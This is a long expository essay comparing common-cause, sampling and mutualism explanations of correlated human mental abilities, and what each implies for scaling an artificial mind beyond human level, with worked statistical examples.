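# What common-cause, sampling and mutualism explanations of correlated abilities predict for a mind beyond human level

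## Correlated abilities and what it means to scale a mind

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at arithmetic, at copying patterns with coloured blocks and at repeating a string of digits from memory, although these tasks seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations across a population the positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904, and researchers have found it in nearly every collection of tests since. They still disagree about its cause. The question now bears on artificial intelligence, because companies are building artificial minds and deliberately making them more capable. If one of these minds came to surpass every human at mathematics, knowing what causes the human correlations might help us predict whether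 its other abilities would rise too.

### The positive manifold and the general factor

These are the correlations among four parts of the WAIS-R, a standard intelligence test for adults, in a Scottish sample.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block design | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | | | |
| Arithmetic | .48 | – | | |
| Block design | .45 | .44 | – | |
| Digit span | .46 | .47 | .32 | – |
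| *Loading on the general factor* | .83 | .68 | .70 | .56 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and at 1 it predicts the other score exactly. The correlation of .48 between vocabulary and arithmetic means that if you pick two people at random, the one with the better vocabulary will also be better at arithmetic about two times in three.

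Larger collections of tests show much the same pattern. *If you are good at one intelligence task does it make you* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports all 1,891 pairwise correlations among 62 tests. Of these, 98 percent were positive, and the average was .41. Even the test least correlated with the others had an average correlation of .18 with them. Participants took only a small random selection of the tests, about eight on average in one group of recruits and about six in the other, so the figures come from many overlapping groups of people, but it is hard to see how that could make so many of the correlations positive. The word "all" in the definition is still slightly too strong. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, reports that archived results from hundreds of IQ tests often contain low, zero and even negative correlations among items.

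The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises these correlations. One common way to estimate it is to combine each person's scores into a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variance, or differences between people. This sum is the first principal component. A test's loading, usually between 0 and 1, is how strongly its scores follow the general factor, and the square of the loading is the share of that test's variance that goes with the factor. Vocabulary, with a loading of .83, shares about 69 percent of its variance with the general factor, while digit span, at .56, shares about 31 percent.

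Across a full battery of human tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) both give that range, and Erceg and colleagues found 45 percent. The figure depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair among *k* tests had the same correlation *r*, the first principal component would account for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. At *r* = .41, that is 56 percent for four tests and 42 percent for sixty-two, so a high share is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

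About half the variance lies outside the general factor, and people with uneven abilities are ordinary. But the factor itself is stable across different choices of tests. Krakauer cites work in which general factors from independently built batteries correlated above .95 with one another.

### Differences between minds and change within one mind

The positive manifold is evidence that people who are better at A are also better at B, which is a claim about differences between minds. People often confuse this with the claim that making one person better at A makes that person better at B. A forecast about scaling a mind depends on the second claim, because scaling is a change within one mind.

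Two quantities can be positively correlated across a population but not within a single member of it, as household spending shows. Families in large houses tend to own expensive cars, because some families have more money than others. But if one family has a fixed 3,000 dollars a month for house and car together, every dollar it adds to the mortgage comes out of its car budget, so the correlation within that family is exactly −1.

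Biologists run into this when they test whether raising young reduces a parent's later survival or reproduction. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (2024) reports that parents that cared for their offspring longer also lived longer afterwards. It is more likely that some parents had more resources overall than that extra care lengthens a parent's life. The sign of the correlation can also depend on how scarce resources are. *Evidence for Environment‐Specific Pace‐of‐Life Syndromes* (2026) reports a tradeoff between present and future reproduction in animals on standard food, and none in animals on richer food.

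This applies to mental abilities too. Von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, give the example of typists. Faster typists are probably also more accurate, but any typist who hurries makes more mistakes. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, describe simulated populations in which each individual varied over time along two, three or four separate dimensions. A model with a single factor could still fit the differences between individuals adequately. So a general factor across people is compatible with each person changing along several independent dimensions.

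A pattern is called ergodic if it is the same across people and within each person. Kievit and colleagues regard this as a very strict requirement that many data sets are unlikely to meet. The usual reading of the general factor, g, ignores this requirement. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, researchers extract g from differences between people, but the theory of general intelligence treats it as something at work inside each person.

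The second statement may still be true. Taller people are heavier, and a child who grows taller also gets heavier, so sometimes both statements hold. Whether they do depends on the cause of the correlation, which we can't infer from the correlation alone.

### Joint growth, divergence and tradeoff

Scaling a mind here means changing a single mind so that at least one of its abilities increases greatly. Scaling can produce *joint growth*, in which every ability rises. It can also produce *divergence*, in which abilities rise at different rates, so the profile becomes less even, or a *tradeoff*, in which raising one ability lowers another.

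Joint growth and divergence can happen at the same time. A mind that becomes a thousand times better at mathematics and ten percent better at judging character has improved at both, but it has also become very lopsided. If its judgement of character had stayed the same, its abilities would have diverged without growing jointly.

We can't use the correlation table to distinguish these outcomes, because correlations don't measure levels of ability. If everybody's arithmetic score rose by fifty points, every number in the table would stay the same.

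### Why "IQ 1000" has no direct meaning

Figures such as IQ 1000 or IQ 3000 turn up in discussions of superhuman AI, but an IQ is in essence a rank within a population, not a quantity like a weight in kilograms. The typical procedure is to rank the raw scores within an age group and then convert the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* follows this procedure in a simulation. On this scale, an IQ of 130 means a score higher than about 98 percent of people of the same age. The top-ranked person among eight billion would have an IQ of about 195, and no higher rank exists in that population. An IQ of 1000 would lie 60 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to about one person in 10^784.

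Some test makers rescale the raw scores directly, without ranking them. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, also covers this method. In principle the method puts no upper limit on IQ, but the number of questions on the test does. Suppose a test has 31 questions, an average score of 16 and a standard deviation of 5. A perfect score then converts to an IQ of 145, whether it comes from a very bright child or from a machine that could have answered ten thousand harder questions.

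Test publishers know that gifted children can reach the maximum scores on their tests. On the WISC–V, a widely used children's test, subtest scores originally stopped at 19, three standard deviations above the average. Pearson's *WISC–V Technical Report 6 Extended Norms* presents new norms, requested by the National Association for Gifted Children, that raise this maximum to 28 and the maximum composite score to 210. The higher limits may well help distinguish one exceptional child from another. But as a literal rank, 210 would mean one child in about nine trillion, which is far more people than have ever lived.

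IQ scores are at best ordinal, according to *A Misuse of IQ Scores*. They rank people, but even within the normal range, the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145.

AI benchmarks have ceilings too. Krakauer counts a benchmark as saturated when the leading models score above 90 percent. Those models then hardly differ on it, and scores that don't vary cannot correlate with scores on other tests.

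*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to give the large numbers a meaning by starting from the difficulty of individual questions instead of from ranks. A person's chance of answering a given question correctly rises along an S-shaped curve as their ability increases. AI models show a similar curve as developers increase effective training compute, which is computation adjusted for better methods. Comparing the widths of the two curves gives very roughly 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. At 50 points each, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take eighteen tenfold increases.

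This definition doesn't need a population of 10^784 people, but its exchange rate is a guess, as its author admits. One commenter also objects that benchmark designers choose how difficult their questions are, so the shape of the curves may reflect those choices more than the models' abilities. The deeper problem here is that a single number for a whole mind makes sense only if its abilities rise more or less together, which is the question at issue. The post's author expects an AI with an IQ of 300 to 500 in mathematics and programming to be less impressive in geology or creative writing. Such an AI would have no obvious single IQ. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the single scale for a similar reason, arguing that an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't justify conclusions about what an AI can do elsewhere.

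It is better to ask about underlying performance, meaning which problems a mind can solve, how hard they are, how quickly it solves them and with how many errors. This measure has no built-in ceiling, since somebody can always write a harder problem. But each ability is measured in its own units. If a mind goes from remembering 7 digits to 70 and from knowing 30,000 words to 60,000, it isn't obvious which ability grew more. Claims of divergence therefore need a common yardstick, such as the spread among humans. Joint growth and tradeoffs are easier to check because they depend only on whether each ability went up or down.

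### Three ways of scaling

What happens to the other abilities may also depend on what somebody does to the mind in order to scale it.

One way to scale a mind is to *improve something all its abilities share*. For a person, this might mean treating an iodine deficiency. The informal explainer *The g-factor explained for mathematicians* lists this deficiency, along with depression and poor sleep, among the few conditions whose correction might substantially raise general ability. For a machine, the natural example is training a larger network on more data. Krakauer describes the year from March 2023 as a period when this kind of scaling dominated and AI labs' models improved fairly uniformly across tasks.

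Another way to scale a mind is to *improve the parts of one ability*. A person can drill mental arithmetic. A developer can train a language model specifically to work through problems step by step, as with OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. Such models did especially well on tests of mathematics and advanced science.

The remaining way is to *add new parts*. An adult who learns to read gains a new skill, and a language model gains something comparable when its developers connect it to a calculator or let it run programs.

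It is not always clear whether training improves one ability or something that all abilities share. Training in step-by-step reasoning could be described either way, because reasoning may be one ability among many or something every ability uses. Which description is right depends partly on why abilities correlate.

### Three explanations and one question

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. One is the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes. The other is a single mental capacity that produces the regularity, and the explanations disagree about whether such a capacity exists.

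- The *common-cause explanation*: abilities correlate because one property of the mind or brain affects them all.
- The *sampling explanation*: abilities correlate because each test draws on many small processes and the draws overlap.
- *Mutualism*: abilities correlate because growth in one helps the others to grow.

On the common-cause view, the general factor represents a cause of test performance. On the sampling and mutualism views, it is a consequence of something else and only summarises performance, as a country's average income summarises what its people earn. More correlations of the same kind will not settle the dispute because, as Conway and colleagues point out, a model with one general ability and a model with overlapping processes are both statistically sufficient to produce the positive manifold.

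The explanations differ in what they imply for a mind that somebody changes. Which of them, if true, gives reason to expect abilities to grow together without limit? The answer may differ among the three ways of scaling, so each explanation has to be considered under all three. If abilities share a common cause, for instance, improving that cause could raise all of them, while drilling arithmetic could do nothing for the rest.

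## From 1904: one cause behind every ability

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman asked whether children who did well at school were also good at telling apart two nearly identical sounds, weights or shades of grey. He tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire one at a time, narrowing the difference until a child could give only eight right answers out of ten. At a preparatory school that mostly trained boys for Harrow, he relied on pitch, using a one-stringed instrument called a monochord. He then compared the boys' results with their ranks in lessons and in music.

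| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| French | .83 | – | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
| English | .78 | .67 | – | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | – | .45 | .51 |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | – | .40 |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between mathematics and hearing which of two notes is higher. Spearman was more struck by their order, because with very few exceptions they get smaller across each row and down each column.

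### Why one cause seemed to fit

Suppose each test score depends on one factor that all the tests share, plus something specific to that test. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the shared factor. A test with a high loading therefore correlates more strongly with the other tests than a test with a low loading does, which produces the order in the table.

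The product rule also has a stricter consequence, which Spearman later made his main test. For any four tests A, B, C and D, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D should equal the correlation of A with D times that of B with C, because both equal the product of the same four loadings. For classics, French, English and pitch, the two products are .45 and .44. For French, English, maths and pitch, they are .30 and .42, a poor match, though the main correlation in this group was based on only 22 boys.

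Positive correlations alone aren't enough to pass this test. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) applied it to seven body measurements of 3,000 men. All of them correlated positively, but for head length, head breadth, finger length and forearm length the two products are .34 and .05. Finger length and forearm length correlate far more closely than a single "size" factor would allow. He reported that nearly all tables of mental tests passed, except where two of the tests were very similar.

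Spearman's other argument from 1904 corrected for errors of measurement, which pull correlations towards zero. He divided the correlation between two kinds of measurement by the square root of the product of the correlations within each kind. In the village, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated .38 on average with the sensory tests. The ratings correlated .55 with one another, and the sensory tests .25. Since .38/√(.55 × .25) is about 1, he concluded that what the ratings had in common was exactly what the sensory tests had in common.

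To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated only .52, but the corrected figure was 1.00, as it should be for two people aiming at the same bands. The village result was still fragile. If the sensory tests had correlated .40 with one another instead of .25, the corrected figure would have been .81, and an error of that size is quite possible with 24 children.

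Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". He estimated that its influence relative to the part specific to each activity ranged from 15:1 to 1:4. He left open what the function was, but thought it was fully developed by about age nine and normally stayed the same into old age, so he was not proposing that anybody could raise it.

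### Mental energy

By 1927 Spearman had proposed mental energy as the common cause. People can see only five or six marbles clearly at once, and doing sums weakens the pull of a hand, by about a fifth in one experiment he cites. He inferred that a mind has a roughly constant total output, which it can move from one activity to another, and that mental energy underlies this output. He thought the energy drove many separate "engines", which he took to be groups of neurons. In his account, a person's g was the amount of energy, and the specific part of each ability was the efficiency of its engine.

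At any moment the engines compete for a fixed supply of energy, so more effort on arithmetic leaves less for everything else. A mind with a larger supply could run all its engines harder. Spearman wanted the same quantity to explain both the competition within one mind and the differences between minds.

Nobody has found such an energy. Spearman called it "extremely hypothetical" and hoped that physiologists would discover it. He also listed more ordinary things that affect the whole brain, including the blood supply and the glands.

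### What the one-factor model predicts

His model survives without the energy. In modern notation it is

*score*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × *g* + *s*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the loading of test *i* and *s*ᵢ is the part specific to that test. Scores and g are in standard deviations of the human population. As a description of a population, the equation is only a way to summarise correlations. To forecast what happens when somebody changes a mind, we have to read it causally and assume that a change in g moves each score by that test's loading.

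Suppose somebody improves what all the abilities share, raising g by 10 standard deviations. A test with a loading of .8 gains 8 standard deviations and a test with a loading of .5 gains 5, which creates a gap of 3 between them. Only about one in 300 ordinary people has a gap that large in that direction. If g rises by 100, the gap is 30, which no human profile resembles. Even the purest common-cause model therefore predicts that abilities will diverge as they grow together, unless all the loadings are equal.

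Real loadings vary widely. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an essay in defence of g, reproduces an analysis of 29 tests whose loadings run from .28, for recognising incomplete pictures, to .78, for applied mathematics problems. The same rise of 10 in g would add 2.8 to the picture score and 7.8 to the mathematics score.

If somebody instead *improves the parts of one ability*, only *s*ᵢ changes. If practice raises the specific part of arithmetic by 10, the arithmetic score rises by 10 and every other score stays the same. The person's average over ten tests still rises by one standard deviation, so anyone who estimates g from that average will record an increase even though g hasn't changed.

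*Adding new parts* also doesn't change the old scores. A new skill has its own loading and its own specific part. If its loading is .6, a mind with a g of 10 should score about 6 on it, provided it can learn the skill as people do. The old abilities improve only if the addition raises g, as extra neurons might, which amounts to improving what all the abilities share.

The analysis of 29 tests required nine narrower factors besides g, each shared by a family of similar tests. Improving one of these factors would raise scores in its family but not in the others. In this model, abilities can all improve together only through g, so it matters a great deal what g is.

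### Candidates for the cause

*Processing speed* is the oldest measurable candidate. In 1904 Spearman used another researcher's data on about 1,100 schoolchildren to calculate that reaction times correlated only .19 with teachers' ratings of ability. Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, revived the idea. According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, he proposed that the speed of very simple operations, such as taking in a symbol or retrieving a memory, contributes to g. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* states that almost all measures of speed correlate moderately with general intelligence.

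The same paper names *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as the main rival. Some theories make it the chief basis of reasoning. A high correlation between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers measure working memory with mental tests, and mental tests correlate with one another anyway. Even digit span, a very simple memory test, had a loading of .56 in the Scottish data. To show that working memory is the cause, researchers would need evidence beyond its correlation with other mental tests.

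Brain size avoids this problem, since researchers can measure it with a scanner, without asking questions. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives correlations with intelligence of .24 from a review of more than 8,000 people, .31 when a reanalysis kept only healthy adults, and .39 when it kept only the studies with better intelligence tests. In a single sample of 18,426 British adults, the correlation was .28. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites a large study that found .19 for reasoning with unfamiliar problems. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) assembled 86 studies to try to settle the disagreement, and also found a positive link. But a correlation of .28 leaves about 92 percent of the variance in intelligence unexplained. Men's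 brains are also considerably larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence, so volume can't be the whole cause.

*Neural efficiency* covers several ideas about how well the brain's parts communicate. The largest recent study, *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026), mapped the wiring of 38,824 brains. Whole-brain measures based on the estimated number of connections had a typical association of .18 with g, compared with .13 for measures of how coherently the fibres run. The number of connections mostly reflects brain size, and the two correlate .80. When the researchers corrected for volume, the average association between individual brain regions and g fell from .10 to .03.

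Studies conflict on how g relates to the layout of the brain's network. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) links g to a "small-world" layout, in which a few long connections join tight local clusters. In the same month, Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reported on research in which such whole-brain measures did not predict cognitive ability, although the connection patterns of particular regions did. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* likewise found that intelligence was not associated with how many connections a region has, but was associated with how widely those connections spread across different brain systems. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, which pooled data from 38,379 people, found no dominant feature in the cortex itself, as no patch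 had an association stronger than .17 in either direction.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues went through much the same list in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) and observed that psychologists did not generally accept any item on it as the single cause, which is still true.

Spearman allowed that several small causes could together make up g, as long as their relative importance was the same in every test. He compared them to income in pounds and francs, which a man can treat as a single sum if the exchange rate is the same everywhere. Speed and brain size, for example, could combine into one g, but if some tests depended more on speed and others more on size, there would be two factors. It seems unlikely that the relative importance of such different properties would be the same for vocabulary, digit span and block design, but nobody has ruled it out.

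### The case that g is a cause

A cause can be real before anyone identifies it, and the defenders of g have more evidence than one table of correlations. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* draws much of its case from a book that Jensen published in 1998. Some of its strongest evidence comes from a study in which separated twins and their relatives took 42 tests from three independent batteries. All 861 correlations between the tests were positive, and the general factors of the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable. A general factor has also appeared in tests designed by psychologists who rejected g. The designers of the CAS battery meant it to measure four separate processes, but its general factor matched that of a conventional battery.

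Jensen also pointed to brain damage, which can destroy one ability and spare another that correlates strongly with it in the population. He compared this to two electric motors running off the same battery. Both slow down when the battery runs down, but either can break without affecting the other. Genetic studies also fit a common cause. The genetic influences on different abilities correlate close to 1, which suggests that largely the same genes affect all of them.

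Researchers have also reported general factors in animals. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, cite general factors that account for 32 percent of the variance in mice, 55 percent in rats and 30 percent across a set of twelve mammals, birds and fish. In honeybees, the factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance in learning tasks with colours and 52 percent in tasks with smells. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports similar evidence for pigeons.

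The bee result is weak. It comes from three tasks and effective samples of about 29 and 21 bees, and in the smell experiment one task loaded .997 on the "general" factor, so the factor was practically that task's score. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues themselves call for replication. The mouse and rat figures rest on many more studies. They make it hard to explain the positive manifold by schooling or by the habits of people who write IQ tests. But the general factors in mice and people need not have the same cause.

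All this shows that g is a very stable summary, but not that it is a single cause. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* more or less accepts this distinction. It concedes that there is no well-validated account of g in the brain, and it compares g to height, which is a sum of bone lengths but still a real difference between people. A summary like this may be enough to predict exam results, but it isn't enough to predict how abilities would scale. A child can grow taller because growth hormone lengthens all the bones together or because a surgeon lengthens only the legs, and a reliable measurement of height doesn't distinguish the two. Measuring g reliably likewise doesn't show whether a single cause raises all the abilities together.

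Some defenders of g also have doubts about a single cause. Van der Maas and colleagues note that Jensen himself argued in places that g may not correspond to one process. In *More Than “Just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) propose two sources of the general correlations, one that causes test scores and one that only summarises other influences. According to *A Gaggle of g’s*, Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson had gone further, calling the general factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon".

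### What unlimited joint growth would need

Even if g is a single cause, every ability will keep rising with it only if g has no upper limit, its straight-line relation to each score holds far outside the measured range, and nothing else starts to limit performance.

The biological candidates do badly on the first condition. Van der Maas and colleagues treat the speed of neurons and the size of neural systems as constraints on how far abilities can grow. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 120 metres per second. Thicker fibres are faster but take up more room, and signals have further to travel in a larger brain. Network efficiency has a maximum by definition, reached when every region connects directly to every other. A machine has more room to improve. Signals in its wires travel around a million times faster than in nerves, though no faster than light, and its working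 memory has no obvious limit apart from the cost of hardware.

Brain size gives a rough check on the straight line. Even if the whole correlation of .28 were causal, raising g by 10 standard deviations would take about 36 standard deviations of brain volume. With an average of 1,200 cubic centimetres and a standard deviation of 120, that means a brain of about 5,500 cubic centimetres, which is larger than an elephant's. Elephants are clever, but they are not 10 standard deviations above us, so volume alone clearly doesn't keep raising g at the human rate. The line may also bend within the human range, since some studies find that abilities correlate less strongly among high scorers.

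The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Because the model adds its two parts together, a large enough g can make up for any weakness. Suppose a Hungarian vocabulary test has a loading of .8, and a mind has never met a word of the language, so its specific part takes 5 standard deviations off its score. With a g of 10, the model still puts it 3 standard deviations above average, better than almost any Hungarian. Its real score would be close to zero until it had some Hungarian to learn from. Thinking a million times faster wouldn't supply a fact the mind had never learned either, and a larger working memory doesn't help with a problem that needs only five items held in mind. The same limit applies to Spearman's engines and Jensen's motors, because extra power is useful only up to what the machine can take.

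Some common causes may limit abilities only when they are in short supply. A poor blood supply or a severe lack of thyroid hormone impairs every mental function, so differences in either could produce positive correlations across a population. Restoring a normal supply would raise all the abilities together, but doubling it in a healthy person would not, because something else then limits each ability.

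## From 1916: tests that draw on overlapping small processes

Spearman believed that only a general factor could produce the orderly pattern in his correlation tables. Without one, he reasoned, tests would fall into separate groups, with high correlations within groups and low ones between them. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that Spearman was assuming the groups don't overlap. If one factor runs through tests A, B and C, and another through C, D and E, the orderly pattern can appear even though no factor runs through all five.

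### Ten tests made of dice

Godfrey Thomson, who taught at Armstrong College in Newcastle, used dice to make his argument without psychological assumptions. If a boy's score on one test is the total of a throw of dice, and his score on a second test is the new total after half the dice are thrown again, the two scores will correlate .5 over many boys. More generally, the correlation is the number of dice the tests share, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of dice in each test. A test of 20 dice and a test of 21 dice that share 5 correlate 5/√(20 × 21), or .24.

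Thomson designed ten imaginary tests that used 145 dice between them. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five, so the design had nothing like a general factor. He and his students then threw all 145 dice once for each of the 36 boys in an imaginary class, making 5,220 throws in all.

He applied Spearman's own check to the results, which compares the columns of the correlation table. If a single factor produces the correlations, the columns should be proportional, so any two should correlate 1 after a correction for chance. The four pairs of columns that met Spearman's standard for inclusion averaged 1.04 (the correction can push the figure slightly above 1), and a stricter version of the check gave 1.01. Anyone who didn't know about the dice would have counted the results as further evidence for a general factor.

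A class larger than 36 would hardly have helped. Thomson also worked out the exact correlations for his ten tests and for a matching set that did have a general factor. The two tables differed by only .016 on average, and he estimated that he would need more than a thousand boys to begin to tell them apart.

He had chosen the overlaps by hand, as he acknowledged after seeing Spearman's comments on the paper. He claimed only that Spearman's check couldn't distinguish a general factor from overlapping ones, and he called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question". He still went on to develop dozens of intelligence tests for selecting school pupils and distributed millions of copies, according to Deary, Brett and colleagues (2025) in *Intelligence, Education, and Society*.

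### The overlap formula

Thomson soon replaced the hand-picked overlaps with random ones. *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients*, his 1919 paper, treats the pattern as a general question in probability. He later used the word "bonds" for the small things that tests draw on. A bond could be almost anything that affects performance, including an inherited gene, a piece of information or a habit of thought.

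Suppose a mind has *N* equally important bonds, whose strengths vary independently from person to person. Test A draws on a random share *p* of them, and test B on a random share *q*.

- A uses *pN* bonds and B uses *qN*.
- Any one bond has a chance *p* of being in A and a chance *q* of being in B, so the tests share about *pqN*.
- By the dice formula, the expected correlation is *pqN*/√(*pN* × *qN*), which simplifies to √(*pq*).

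With 1,000 bonds and tests that use 300 each, the tests share about 90, and the correlation is 90/300, or .3.

Since √(*pq*) is √*p* times √*q*, the formula has the same form as Spearman's rule that a correlation is the product of two loadings. Here a test's loading is √*p*, which is also its correlation with the total strength of all the bonds, so the general factor in this model is that total.

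On this reading, vocabulary, which has a loading of .83 in the Scottish data, uses about 69 percent of the bonds, and digit span, with a loading of .56, uses about 31 percent. The average correlation of .41 that Erceg and colleagues found would mean that a typical test uses about two fifths of the bonds. So even if each bond is small, each test has to draw on a large share of them. This is hard to check because nobody knows how to count bonds.

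The explanation also attributes the positive manifold more to tests than to minds. The bonds are independent, so a person with one strong bond is no more likely than anyone else to have another. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that the correlations would disappear if somebody could build tests that each measured only one thing.

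### Shalizi's simulation and the revival of 2009

The statistician Cosma Shalizi repeated Thomson's argument with a computer simulation in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He simulated 11 tests, the number in the WAIS-R, and 500 abilities that the tests could share. Each test drew on a random selection of 154 to 479 of these, plus 26 to 473 abilities of its own. There were 2,766 abilities in total, all independent of one another.

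He then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance, with loadings from .42 to .96, and a standard statistical test gave no sign that a second factor was needed. Yet only 3 of the 500 shared abilities entered all 11 tests.

That run happened to give a high figure. When Shalizi redrew the abilities a thousand times, the single factor accounted for 29 percent on average, below the usual 40 to 60 percent for human tests. His method, though, gives figures several points lower than the first principal component would. He didn't offer the simulation as a serious model of thought, and he thought its worst fault was that one factor fitted the scores too well. Real tests also have narrower factors, such as the nine in the analysis of 29 tests. Draws that aren't quite random could produce these, since two arithmetic tests presumably share more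 bonds than they would by chance.

Psychologists had mostly forgotten Thomson's model when Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). They argued that it could compete with Spearman's model on statistical and biological grounds, and that no statistical analysis could tell the two apart. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013), showed how to fit Thomson's model to real scores. It also allowed people to have different numbers of bonds, which Spearman had apparently thought the model ruled out.

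Brain imaging provides some support. *Fractionating Human Intelligence* reports simulations, based on brain scans, in which a general factor arises because mental tasks recruit several brain networks together. The simulations involve a few large networks rather than a thousand bonds, but the overlap produces correlations in the same way.

Shalizi's later notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggest checking how many dimensions people's scores vary along, instead of looking at correlations. If a few factors determine all the scores, there must be only a few dimensions apart from random noise, whereas thousands of bonds impose no such limit. He lists this as an idea for somebody to try. The models also differ more directly in what they predict when somebody alters a mind.

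### Scaling a mind made of bonds

To forecast the effect of a change, we have to assume that each score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds the test uses. In the same pool of 1,000 bonds, tests A and B use 300 each, and we add a test C that uses 600. The table gives the gains in standard deviations of the human population.

| Test | Bonds used | Every bond improved | Only A's 300 bonds improved | 1,000 new bonds that only A uses |
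|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | +10 | +10 | rises |
| B | 300 | +10 | +3 | no change |
| C | 600 | +14 | +4 | no change |

*Improving every bond* raises scores on every test. Each bond in the example improves by only 0.58 of a standard deviation, and more than a quarter of people are already that far above average on any given bond. Test scores rise by many more standard deviations because an ordinary person's strong and weak bonds mostly cancel out, whereas here all of them improve at once. A mind could therefore score 10 standard deviations above average on a test with every part still in the normal human range. If the general factor were one property, such as processing speed, that property would have to go far beyond anything found in humans.

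C gains more than A and B because it uses more bonds. The gains are proportional to the loadings, as in Spearman's model, so the profile becomes less even at the same rate.

*Improving only A's bonds* also strengthens the 90 that B shares, so B gets 30 percent of A's gain. C gets 42 percent. These percentages match the correlations of B and C with A, and the same is true for any pair of tests in the model. At the average human correlation of .41, raising one ability by 10 standard deviations would raise a typical other ability by about 4. In Spearman's model, improving the specific part of one ability does not improve the others.

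This forecast assumes that practice improves all of A's bonds equally, which it may not. B gains nothing if practice strengthens only the 210 bonds that A doesn't share with it, and gains as much as A if practice strengthens only the 90 they share. But in any realistic case, the practised ability improves more than most of the others.

*Adding 1,000 new bonds that only A uses* improves performance on A but on no other test. If the new bonds vary in strength from one mind to another, they also lower the correlation between A and B to 90/√(1,300 × 300), or about .14. A population of such minds would then show a weaker positive manifold, although none of them had become worse at anything. If the new bonds were identical in every mind, the correlation would stay at .3.

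So far, the bonds could improve indefinitely. Suppose instead that the pool is fixed and each bond is either present or absent, like a fact that somebody either knows or doesn't. Every test then has a ceiling. If each bond is present in half of all people, the average person has 150 of the 300 that A uses, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. A mind with all 300 would reach the ceiling on A, 17 standard deviations above average. On C the ceiling would be about 24 standard deviations above average. Both ceilings are far beyond any human score, and a mind could pass them only by adding new bonds.

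Sampling therefore predicts divergence but not tradeoffs. Strengthening a bond raises scores on every test that uses it and leaves other scores unchanged, so no score falls. A tradeoff requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how many bonds a mind can build or keep. Suppose a mind has reached a limit of 1,000 bonds. To gain 100 new bonds for A, it must lose 100 others, which we can assume come at random from the 700 that A doesn't use. B uses 210 of those 700, so it loses about 30 of its 300 bonds.

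Time can impose a budget like this. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) give the example of someone who becomes an expert at chess and may have no time left to specialise in anything else. But a shortage of time would have the same effect if abilities had a common cause.

### The objections of Eysenck and Jensen

The psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen thought the evidence was against sampling. One of their objections was that some very narrow tests have high loadings. Jensen's example, which *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* quotes, was Raven's matrices, abstract pattern puzzles that require almost no knowledge. They have some of the highest loadings of any test and correlate strongly with vocabulary, which seems to require quite different skills.

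A defender of sampling can reply that a test may be narrow in content but still use many processes. To solve one of these puzzles, a person has to notice features, remember them, try out rules and reject the ones that fail. This seems plausible to me as far as it goes, but Jensen had anticipated it. He said it was circular to infer shared elements from a high correlation when the theory couldn't predict which tests would share them.

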